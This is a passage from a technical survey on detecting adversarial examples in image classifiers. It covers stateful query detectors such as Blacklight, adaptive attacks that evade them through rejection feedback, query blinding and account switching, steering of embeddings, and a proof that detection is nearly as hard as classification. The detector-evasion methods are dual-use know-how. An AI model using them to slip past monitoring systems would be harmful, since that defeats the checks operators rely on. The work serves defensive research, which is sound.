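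The detectors' successes are less certain than their failures because the attack could have been stronger. It took only 20 steps, never restarted from a new point, and used the weighted sum that Bryniarski and colleagues had found wasteful. On MNIST, the perturbation budget was also a third of the usual 0.3. A stronger attack might break the detectors that survived on the two sets of digits, but it would not reverse the failures on photographs.

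## The case for hidden detectors that compare successive queries

Most of the attacks in the last section relied on the detector's weights, which users of an online classifier do not have. Supporters of the middle position in the dispute focus on such online services. They accept that recognising a single perturbed image has proved very difficult, and instead look for signs that someone is in the process of making one. This approach, called stateful detection, compares each query with earlier ones, ideally using a similarity rule that the attacker never sees.

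### Why black-box attacks send similar queries

A black-box attacker who estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs needs many queries close to the same image. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, write a typical estimate as

g ≈ (b / qμ) · Σⱼ [ℓ(x + μuⱼ) − ℓ(x)] · uⱼ,

where ℓ is the attacker's loss, u₁ to u_q are random directions, μ is the size of the step and b is a scaling constant. Each bracket measures how much the loss rises in one direction. The steps have to be small, because a long step would measure the average slope over a distance instead of the slope at x. The attacker also needs many of them, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and each query tests only one direction. The attack repeats the estimate after every move, which produces a long run of near-duplicates.

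Label-only attacks also send queries close together, because a small change alters the label only near a decision boundary. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

### A secret encoder and a record for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed what they believed was the first detector to use this pattern against adversarial examples. It handles each query as follows:

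1. Compute the query's embedding, a list of 256 numbers.
2. Find the 50 nearest embeddings among the earlier queries from the same account, and average their distances from the new one.
3. Flag the query if this average is below a threshold. Otherwise, add the embedding to the account's record.
4. After a flag, clear the record and ban the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.

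The encoder, which computes the embeddings, learns from pairs of images with a form of the contrastive loss. A matching pair is a training image and an altered copy, such as one that is rotated, shifted or brighter, and a non-matching pair is two different images. This task is easier than finding a perturbation because the encoder can ignore small changes rather than having to react to them.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. Suppose the detector used only the three nearest embeddings and a threshold of 1.4. If a query is at distances of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 6.0 from four earlier ones, the three smallest average 1.1, so the detector flags it. If the distances are 0.1, 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0, the three smallest average 3.5 and the query passes, so a user can upload the same photograph twice without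 being flagged. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, though the gain is small beyond 50. The drawback is that the detector can't flag anything until a new account has made 50 queries.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is low compared with the 5% common in tests of other detectors, but a ban is a heavier penalty than one refused answer. If every query carries an independent 0.1% risk, an honest user who sends 1,000 images has a 63% chance of being banned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

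They tested two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.05. NES estimates gradients from random nearby points. The Boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves along the boundary towards the original. The table gives averages for successful attacks, and each detection would cost the attacker an account:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
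|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| NES, learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary, learned disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Attack through a local substitute, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The first two rows show that the detector does not stop a determined attacker, but the attack requires more resources. The detector caught the unmodified attacks about as often as its design allows. Its record needs 50 entries before it can trigger a flag, and the record resets after each flag. Zheng and colleagues note that Q queries can therefore cause at most Q/51 detections. For the Boundary attack's 14,720 queries, that limit is 288.

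Zheng and colleagues used the same rule with an explicitly Siamese encoder against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker surrounds images with a pattern that makes someone else's classifier do a different job, such as sorting pictures of skin lesions. Their encoder was only 63% to 64% accurate at telling whether two ImageNet pictures belonged to the same class, but the detector still raised 83% to 97% of the maximum possible number of alarms. Attack queries are evidently so alike that even a weak similarity network can group them, at least when the attacker does not try to disguise them. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who disguise their queries.

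### Disguised queries and the value of secrecy

Chen and colleagues tested disguised queries, a technique they call query blinding. The attacker alters each image before sending it so that successive queries look less alike but the classifier still gives a useful answer. The alteration can be simple, such as a change in brightness, or it can be made by a network trained for the purpose.

These tests are the best evidence that the learned encoder helps. With strong brightness changes, it produced 481 detections, compared with 60 for a version of the detector that measured plain L2 distance between images. Against the learned disguise, the counts were 97 and 12. With milder changes, the two versions did equally well. The brightness result somewhat overstates the encoder's advantage, because its training included brightness changes. The learned disguise is a fairer test, and it cut detections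 to little more than a third of the maximum.

Chen and colleagues argue that keeping the encoder secret makes it very hard to fool directly, the approach that white-box attacks took against other detectors. Outsiders cannot see an image's embedding or the encoder's distance between two images. They can see only whether the service bans an account, which by the paper's calculation reveals at most about 5.6 bits of information per account. Learning enough to imitate the encoder would probably take thousands of accounts, and delaying the bans would make them even less informative.

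The calculation covers only what an attacker can learn from the service. An attacker could instead train a similar encoder on public images and make disguises for it that might also fool the hidden one. Carlini and Wagner had found that keeping a detector's weights secret gave little protection against this kind of transfer. Chen and colleagues mention the possibility for their learned disguise but leave it to future work.

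They also estimated how much time or money an attack would take if the attacker used a single account and somehow knew when a ban was near. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, an attack that would cause 97 detections would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out old entries by submitting unrelated images, but the fees would be about $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector.

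### Attacks that leave no trail

A record of queries cannot reveal a transfer attack, because the attacker prepares it offline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector has this limit. They propose combining the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on examples made against several other networks.

On CIFAR-10, that training cut the success of transferred fast gradient sign attacks from 73.8% to 14.4%. It also raised the classifier's error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The combination therefore requires retraining and lowers accuracy, both of which a detector is supposed to avoid.

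Attackers can also combine the two approaches by preparing most of the attack offline and using queries only to finish it. When Zheng and colleagues tried this with reprogramming, queries in one task fell from 110,400 to 14,400 and detections from about 1,800 to about 200, while the attack worked at least as well.

Services that return confidence scores are harder to protect. Scores carry more information than labels, and neural networks often behave almost linearly over short distances, so an attacker can infer the scores near an image from queries further away. Chen and colleagues found that a version of NES using this method succeeded against their detector. An operator using their design should therefore return only labels.

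### Blacklight and the problem of cheap accounts

The threat of a ban deters only people who cannot easily get another account. Li, Shan and colleagues point out that online attackers often control many fake accounts and can continue one attack across all of them. A detector that keeps a separate record of queries for each account makes this easy, because every new account starts with an empty one.

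Blacklight keeps one record for all users. It rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts, so a false alarm costs an honest user one answer. A shared record grows quickly, so Blacklight replaces the learned encoder with a much faster comparison based on hashes, which are short codes computed from pieces of data:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
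2. Write the values in a single row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. Compute a hash of each run, using a secret random number that changes whenever the record is cleared.
4. Keep the 50 numerically largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier image.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so two nearly identical images usually have nearly identical fingerprints. The hashes are difficult to reverse, and an attacker who does not know the secret number cannot predict which hashes the fingerprint will include.

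Li, Shan and colleagues ran five attacks, each with up to 100,000 queries, on four image sets. Blacklight detected every attack, and none succeeded when Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 96% to 99.6% of the queries in four of the attacks and 69% of those in the Boundary attack. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged at most 1.8% of queries, and 78% to 100% of attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded against it.

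The 1.8% figure is a poor measure of the encoder's ability to recognise similar images, because a detector that clears its record after each flag can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. The comparison shows the weakness of separate records and bans, but not that hashes recognise similar images better than a learned encoder. Blacklight's clearer advantage is speed. Its search time hardly changed as the record grew, while the encoder-based search slowed in proportion to the number of stored queries.

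Blacklight also withstood its designers' adaptive tests. Noise strong enough to disrupt the fingerprints generally also ruined the attack. An attacker could wait for the record to clear after each rejection, but if it was cleared daily, the fastest such attack would have taken about three years.

### What attackers learn from rejections

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that these defences leak information to attackers. A rejection means that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and an answer means that it was different enough. Their attack uses this feedback to estimate how far apart queries must be, then adjusts its search to stay just beyond that distance. The attacker does not need to know which detector is in place.

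They tested four defences. Besides Chen and colleagues' detector and Blacklight, these were PIHA, which uses a hash designed to reflect an image's appearance, and IIoT-SDA, which applies a learned encoder to malware. The table gives the most successful of six attacks in each test, with a range where there was more than one image set:

| Defence | Record | Response | Ordinary attack | Attack that uses the feedback |
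|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Shared | Reject | 0% | 99% to 100% |
| PIHA | Shared | Reject | 28% to 39% | 99% to 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Per account | Reject | 91% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | Per account | Ban | – | 100%, by switching accounts |

The often-quoted rise in attack success from almost 0% to almost 100% applies to Blacklight, the strongest of the four detectors. Some ordinary attacks already worked against PIHA and IIoT-SDA. Even with feedback, success rates against Blacklight on ImageNet ranged from 38% to 100%, depending on the attack.

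Once a short test had revealed that Chen and colleagues' detector banned accounts, ordinary attacks succeeded with 2 to 21 accounts, far fewer than the 97 used in its designers' best attack. Newer attacks need fewer queries, and some in this comparison also used confidence scores or accepted any wrong label. SurFree, which uses only labels, needed an average of 146 queries and three accounts.

Rejecting queries, as Blacklight does, probably leaks more about the similarity rule than banning accounts does. An attacker facing bans loses an account each time the detector reacts, while an attacker facing Blacklight gets the same information and loses only one query. Switching from bans to rejections dealt with the problem of cheap accounts but weakened the argument that the similarity rule would stay secret.

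The extra cost to attackers was also small. Against CIFAR-10, NES with confidence scores needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest increase, for a label-only attack on ImageNet, was about $18.

Feng and colleagues tried several ways to fix Blacklight. A stricter similarity rule raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Neither using other hashes nor combining Blacklight with PIHA helped. Answering randomly instead of rejecting queries might confuse an attacker, but it could also mislabel an unperturbed image.

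The same weakness appears with text. *Proactive Detection of Query Based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* reports a detection rate above 99.9% for standard attacks that search for a misleading wording. Feng and colleagues found that Blacklight stopped one such attack completely, but a preliminary version of the attack that used Blacklight's feedback succeeded 78% of the time, changing about 20% of the words.

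Two papers from 2026 describe ways to get past Blacklight with little or no probing of this kind. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack with a randomised version that avoids matching fingerprints, in tests where Blacklight caught 95% to 100% of rival attacks. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) explain in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a fast similarity rule only approximates the similarity the designer cares about, so an attacker can look for similar images that the rule treats as far apart. Any fast substitute for a full comparison may have this weakness.

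### Looking at the whole sequence

Newer defences look at how queries develop instead of only at the nearest match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones to form a graph. An attack samples points around an image, then moves to a new image and repeats the process, so its queries form a tree, while ordinary queries form scattered groups. A statistical filter removes most harmless queries, and a graph neural network classifies the rest by how they are linked.

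With a false positive rate of 0.04%, this design reduced the success rate of Feng and colleagues' attack to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The result is promising because keeping each query just different enough from the last does not hide the shape of the search. However, both adaptive strategies tested were older than the graph design, and an attacker who knew about the graph could try to disguise its shape.

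*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) presents a detector that looks for the patterns attacks leave in the changes from one query to the next. This approach, too, moves away from comparing the images themselves.

### False alarms from a fixed camera

All these detectors rely on the assumption that honest users seldom send long runs of similar images. That is reasonable for people uploading holiday photographs but wrong for a security camera, which repeatedly sends nearly the same scene. Choosing a threshold by streaming unrelated training images does not reveal this problem.

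Lee and colleagues measured it with sequences of 50 queries. The table shows how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged, first with its CIFAR-10 settings and then with its ImageNet settings:

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, standard | Blacklight, retuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100, 100 | 53, 41 | 100, 100 |
| Successive camera frames | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
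| One image with varying random noise | 97, 76 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Unrelated images | 0, 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After retuning, Blacklight no longer raised the false alarms, but it missed about half of the attacks. Lee and colleagues' detector avoids this trade-off with two phases. The first collects similar queries using a looser rule than Blacklight's, with secret random rounding to make the rule harder for attackers to work out. The second checks how the classifier's confidence changes over the sequence.

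An attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence in the original label tends to drift. With a fixed camera, it should merely fluctuate. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series are correlated with earlier values. If ρₖ is the correlation between values k places apart in a series of length n, the test statistic is

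n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k).

A detector might examine a series of 15 queries and compare only the scores of neighbouring ones. A correlation of 0.6 gives a test statistic of 6.6, and unrelated scores would produce one at least that large about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7, for which the probability is about 39%. The detector flags a series if this probability is below 2.5%, so it would flag the first series and pass the second. The operator can run this test even if users see only labels, because the classifier computes the scores anyway.

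The camera results are encouraging, but the classifier's confidence may also change steadily without an attack, such as when a car approaches the camera or daylight fades. A camera service would need to test the second phase on many such scenes before relying on it.

The evidence that the defense works against informed attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues used Feng and colleagues' method to run two attacks against the first phase alone, on 20 images from each of two sets, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% with a limit of 100,000 queries. Most of those successes had taken far fewer than 50,000 queries, so the lower limit is unlikely to explain the difference, and the new attacks were probably weaker than the originals. Lee and colleagues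 did not test an attacker who tries to hide the drift in confidence from the second phase.

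## Do perturbed inputs stand apart in learned features?

Detectors that judge one input at a time rest on four assumptions:

- A perturbation that fools the classifier also shifts the second network's embedding, far enough to put it out of line with the reference.
- An attacker cannot steer that embedding to a place where it would pass.
- Future perturbations resemble those the designer used to train or tune the detector.
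- Unusual clean inputs do not look like perturbed ones.

How far a perturbation must shift the embedding to be detected depends on the detector's design. A detector like BEYOND, which compares an input with altered copies of itself, works only if the embedding moves. A detector that checks the classifier's label against the nearest group of clean examples can work even if the embedding doesn't move, but it fails if the embedding moves into the group with the false label.

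### Where ordinary attacks land

Early evidence favoured separation. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, took features from an intermediate layer of OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, and found the 1,000 training images nearest to each input. If neighbour i has class cᵢ and lies at distance dᵢ, the support for the classifier's label c is

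Σ (1/dᵢ²) · [cᵢ = c] / Σ (1/dᵢ²),

where the bracket is 1 if the neighbour belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. With two cats at distance 1 and one dog at distance 2, the label "dog" has a support of 0.25/2.25, or 0.11. The detector rejects labels with too little support.

The test used 1,000 photographs that OverFeat classified correctly, along with versions perturbed by the fast gradient sign method and by Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change. A very low threshold removed over 40% of the fast gradient sign images and over 50% of the Szegedy images, while keeping more than 98% of the clean photographs. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the detector was about 70% accurate with the raw features and about 85% accurate after they were rescaled and compressed to 256 numbers. The amount of separation therefore depends on how the designer measures distance.

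Carrara and colleagues expected perturbed inputs to be separable because deep features match visual similarity well and the attacks were designed to change only the final label, not the representation. The second reason applies to the attacks of the time and would not hold for an attacker who targeted the representation.

SimCat offers some support for the first reason, since distances in its embedding space correlate with how often people notice a perturbation. However, Moayeri and Feizi found that plain pixel distance tracks human judgement about equally well. The correlation is also a problem for detection, because the least visible perturbations, which attackers prefer, would move the embedding least. SimCat can still work because it uses a direction in which perturbed images differ from clean ones, not the distance from an original, which it does not have.

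Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, found much less separation in the last hidden layer of CIFAR-10 classifiers under PGD attacks. In an ordinary classifier, perturbed truck images that the classifier labeled "bird" were in the middle of the bird images. For more robust classifiers, they divided the average distance between the misclassified images and clean images of the false class by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio of 1 means the misclassified images are, on average, as close to the clean images as the clean images are to one another.

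| Image set and L∞ budget | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with a triplet loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.31 | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 25/255 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 8/255 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 25/255 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A ratio near 1 gives a distance threshold little basis for separating the two groups, though other detectors could still work if the groups differ in direction. The triplet loss in the last column uses a perturbed image as the anchor, a clean image of its true class as the match, and the nearest clean image of another class in the batch as the non-match. Compared with other robust training methods, training with this loss raised a detector's area under the ROC curve by up to 6.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.4 on Tiny ImageNet. It also requires retraining the classifier, and the attacks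 did not target the detector.

The two studies' results probably differ because they used different layers and attacks. A classifier computes its label from the last hidden layer with a linear formula, so an image with the wrong label must already lie on the wrong side of the boundary between classes in that layer, though it need not in an intermediate layer. PGD also pushes images further past the boundary than the attack that searches for the smallest change.

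### Steering an embedding

A year before Carrara and colleagues' paper, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) described an attack on the representation itself in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They chose a source image, a "guide" image from another class, and a layer of the network. They then changed the source until the layer's output was as close as possible to its output for the guide, while limiting how far each pixel value could move so that the image still looked like the source to a person. The objective was of the same kind that Tramèr and colleagues later applied to raw scores, and it did not include a label.

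On CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a limit of 10/255 cut the distance to the guide in the last hidden layer to 12% of its original value, on average. A limit of 5/255 cut it to 32%. In a test of 100 pairs at the larger limit, 95% of the perturbed images received the guide's label and none kept the source's. In 71% of pairs, the perturbed image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. Sabour and colleagues also found that the perturbed images did not look like outliers among the guide's neighbours.

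The same tests gave a different result for attacks designed only to cause a wrong label. Those images were not especially close to their nearest neighbours, and their features fitted poorly with the clean features around them. This helps explain why Carrara and colleagues' detector worked. The attacks used against it were not designed to produce natural-looking features, so the separation between perturbed and clean features came partly from the attacker's goal.

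Steering does not seem to depend on what the network has learned. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's weights with suitably scaled random ones, the attack brought images about as close to their guides in the last hidden layer as it had with the trained weights. Training the second network on different data or with a different loss is therefore unlikely, by itself, to prevent steering.

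The attack tended to fall short of its target on a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it often needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Detectors may therefore look more resistant to steering on small images than they would be on full-sized photographs.

SimCat did not work well against a related attack, data poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered images into a classifier's training set. One kind, feature collision, gives an altered image nearly the same embedding as an image the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel. SimCat separated poisoned images from clean ones with 64.5% accuracy across five kinds of poisoning, and 70.5% when Moayeri and Feizi left out feature collision. The attacker had used the same encoder as SimCat, so feature collision put poisoned images close to clean ones in the embedding space SimCat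 used to tell them apart.

### Attacks on networks trained for similarity

Sabour and colleagues attacked classifiers. A network trained to compare images might be harder to disturb, but Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, found that it is not. They trained networks with the contrastive and triplet losses, then used PGD to push each test image away from its nearest match. The L∞ budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class, for networks with the contrastive loss:

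| Test images | Clean | Attacked | Clean, after adversarial training | Attacked, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| Web pages | 78.2% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 56.7% |

Networks trained with the triplet loss did about as badly on the first three sets and worse on web pages, where 20.8% of attacked images still had a correct match. Adversarial training helped considerably and only modestly reduced accuracy on clean images, but the attacks still lowered performance a lot.

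These attacks pushed images out of their own class without targeting a particular new one. To evade a detector that checks the classifier's label against the embedding, an attacker must also move the embedding into the class that the classifier predicts. The results therefore show that similarity networks are easy to disturb, but not that an attacker can place embeddings wherever they choose. Sabour and colleagues' objective is a natural way to attempt this.

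By contrast, *Metric Learning Versus Classification for Facial Recognition Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack*, a master's report by Mchechesi (2023), found that face recognition networks trained for similarity were generally less vulnerable than classifiers, and that a network with a triplet loss did best. The comparison was based on the networks' confidence in right and wrong answers, which is weaker evidence than the success rate of an attack aimed directly at embedding distances. A network that is less vulnerable than an ordinary classifier can also still be easy to attack.

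The most recent attack concerns signatures, the original task of Siamese networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, trained a network to generate perturbations that make matching pairs look different and non-matching pairs look alike. The main target was MarkMatch, which judges whether the same hand made two marks on ballots. Its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 38.6%, worse than guessing on a balanced set of pairs. The average cosine between embeddings fell from 0.70 to −0.17 for matching pairs and rose from 0.04 to 0.23 for non-matching ones, so non-matching pairs became more similar on average than matching ones.

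Three systems for checking signatures also failed. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% for SigNet, from 98.2% to 32.4% for SigScatNet, and from 97.0% to 50.1% for a third system. In a separate test, randomly transforming MarkMatch's images before the comparison raised its accuracy under attack only from 36% to 48%.

Zhao and colleagues perturbed both images in every pair, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. How much this matters for a detector depends on what it compares the input with. If it uses a stored clean example, the attacker can change only one of the two images, which should make the attack harder. If it uses a processed copy of the input, a change to the input also affects the copy, although the attacker cannot set the two independently.

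The generator also needed full access to the target network during training, though not afterwards. Attacks on MarkMatch were weaker without that access. Perturbations made on a substitute network reduced MarkMatch's accuracy to 73.6%, and an attack using about 430 queries per pair reduced it only to 91.9%.

### Transfer between similarity networks and classifiers

An attacker who does not have the detector's weights has to hope that one perturbation works on both networks. Kulkarni (2018), in *Siamese networks for generating adversarial examples*, tested whether perturbations carry over from a Siamese network to a classifier:

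1. Send 5,000 unrelated images to the classifier and record its labels. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, these were photographs of food.
2. Form pairs of these images, and train a Siamese network to predict whether the classifier gave both the same label.
3. Perturb one image of a pair until the Siamese network changes its answer.
4. Add the best perturbation found in this way to the classifier's ordinary test images.

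A single perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.3 changed the classifier's label for 36% of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of size 0.1 changed about 43% of labels. In both cases, the perturbations changed more labels than random noise of the same size.

This shows that similarity networks and classifiers can share weaknesses even when their tasks and architectures differ. But the test favoured transfer because the Siamese network had been trained on the classifier's outputs. The perturbation size of 0.1 is also more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

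A perturbation that transfers to the second network can still be detected, because a label check misses the attack only if both networks make the same mistake. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog and the second network labels it as a fox, the detector raises an alarm. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks also misclassified 54% of the images they had steered on one network, but usually not with the guide's label. An attacker who ignores the second network may therefore change an image's embedding there without controlling where it goes. This fits Adam and colleagues' triplet detector, which caught most of the perturbed digits that fooled both of its networks.

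### Shared fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation for why a perturbation made for one network can affect another. Images contain patterns that, under this proposal, predict the label well but are easy to disrupt and meaningless to people. Ordinary training rewards anything that improves accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with visible ones such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will mislead both.

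The formal version treats a feature f as a function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

that is, if its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose one feature averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.2, while another averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. Both help classify clean images. Under attack, the first still averages 0.6, but the second falls to −0.2 and indicates the wrong class.

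Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on images whose labels looked wrong. They perturbed each training image until an existing classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the image to match. An image that looked like a cat might therefore be labelled as a dog. A new network trained only on these images correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for random guessing.

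In a harder version, the false label depended on the true one, so every cat, for instance, was given the same wrong label. The visible content was now consistently paired with the wrong class, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for clean images.

They also trained five network designs on images from the harder version, made with the ResNet-50 classifier. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images, as the hypothesis predicts.

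If the hypothesis is right, a detector trained on the same images and labels as the classifier will probably share some of its weaknesses. A perturbation that fools the classifier may then also move the detector's embedding towards the same wrong class, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. A different architecture or a contrastive loss would not remove the patterns that both models learn from the data. Training the detector without labels, as SimCat does with its encoder, might reduce the overlap, but a designer would have to measure that.

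Another response is to make the second network ignore fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. Such a network could suit a detector that checks labels, because the embedding of a perturbed cat image would stay near those of other cat images. It would suit a detector like BEYOND less well, since that detector cannot find a perturbation that leaves the embedding unchanged.

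Fragile features may be hard to remove completely. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this connection to make adversarial examples that transfer to other networks with a chosen label. An attacker needs this kind of transfer to get past a label check, but Sabour and colleagues seldom saw it.

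The hypothesis does not explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite perturbations constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Steering also works on networks with random weights, which have learned no features from data. Shared fragile features can explain how an attacker beats a detector by accident, but an attacker with the detector's weights can beat it without them.

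### Unfamiliar attacks and unusual clean inputs

A detector's accuracy on a new attack depends heavily on the attack. SimCat did fairly well on unfamiliar attacks on average, but its results varied widely. When trained on seven attacks and tested on the eighth, it was right 80.1% of the time on an attack designed to limit visible change, but only 51.1% of the time on Carlini and Wagner's attack, barely better than guessing. Training on a single attack was even riskier. A detector trained only on an attack on JPEG compression scored 50.2% on the others.

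An attacker can also choose the attack after the designer has finished tuning the detector. A detector trained on the signs that ordinary label attacks leave in feature space will not necessarily recognise a steered image, which lacks those signs. Sabour and colleagues left open whether training on steered images would help.

Clean inputs that are unusual for their class can be mistaken for perturbed ones. To remove about 80% of perturbed images, Carrara and colleagues also had to reject up to 10% of the clean photographs that OverFeat had classified correctly. Even with a very low threshold, they rejected about 10% of the clean photographs that OverFeat had misclassified, compared with less than 2% of those it had classified correctly. Flagging a likely misclassification can be useful, but it is not evidence of an attack.

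Perturbed images were hardest to catch when the false class resembled the true one, such as when a wine bottle was labelled as a soda bottle. Clean images of similar classes are also easy to confuse, so a stricter threshold for those classes would catch more attacks but reject more clean images of bottles.

The problem is worse for classes absent from the similarity network's training data. On Panum and colleagues' bird photographs, the nearest neighbour of a clean image belonged to the wrong species 41% of the time. A detector that flagged every such mismatch would reject about two in five clean images, even if the classifier never made a mistake. Similarity networks can handle new classes without retraining, but their matches are not reliable enough to detect perturbed inputs.

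### Measuring separation for a given detector

As the adaptive attacks on other detectors showed, an ordinary attack cannot settle whether perturbed inputs stand apart. The useful quantity is the lowest suspicion score that any successful attack on an image can achieve. For a clean image x with label y, a classifier f, a detector score s and a budget ε, this is

m(x) = min s(x′), subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

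The measurement has three steps:

1. Score a varied set of clean inputs, including rare views and difficult classes, and set the threshold τ at an acceptable false positive rate.
2. For each test image that the classifier labels correctly, search for the least suspicious perturbed version that the classifier gets wrong. The search can use the combined attack objective, and can also try steering the embedding towards clean images of the false class.
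3. Count how often m(x) is at or below τ. These are the images for which an attack can pass.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and an ordinary attack on one image produces a score of 0.9, so the detector catches it. If the search then finds another wrongly labelled version with a score of 0.35, the image is still vulnerable.

Repeating the search with a substitute for the second network would show how much of the separation depends on secrecy, and testing several budgets would show where the separation fails.

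The result is more conclusive when the detector fails. Any search gives only an upper limit on m(x), because a better search might find a less suspicious image. If many of the scores found are below the threshold τ, the detector does not separate perturbed inputs from clean ones at that budget. If few are, the detector has withstood only that search, and a better one might still succeed unless m(x) is proved to stay above τ.

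## Is detecting a perturbed input easier than classifying it correctly?

Besides searching for attacks, one can judge a detector's claim by working out what else would have to be true if it held.

Being able to flag a perturbed input instead of classifying it helps less than it seems to. Given a perturbed photograph of a cat, a classifier alone must return "cat". A system with a detector can either return "cat" or flag the photograph, so it fails only if it accepts the photograph under a wrong label. However, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a system that can detect perturbations up to some size can be converted into one that classifies correctly under perturbations half as large, if computing time is unlimited.

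### Turning a detector into a classifier

A classifier and its detector together form a system that either labels an input or flags it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either flags or correctly labels every other input within ε of x. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a system that flags everything.

Tramèr builds from this system a new classifier that never flags. Given an input x̂, it works as follows:

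1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the system flags x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Suppose x̂ lies within ε/2 of a clean image x on which the system is robust. The new classifier is then always right:

- If the system accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x.
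- If the system flags x̂, the search cannot come up empty. The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts it.
- The search may find some other accepted point x′ instead of x. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The system gives no wrong labels within ε of x, so the label of x′ is right too.

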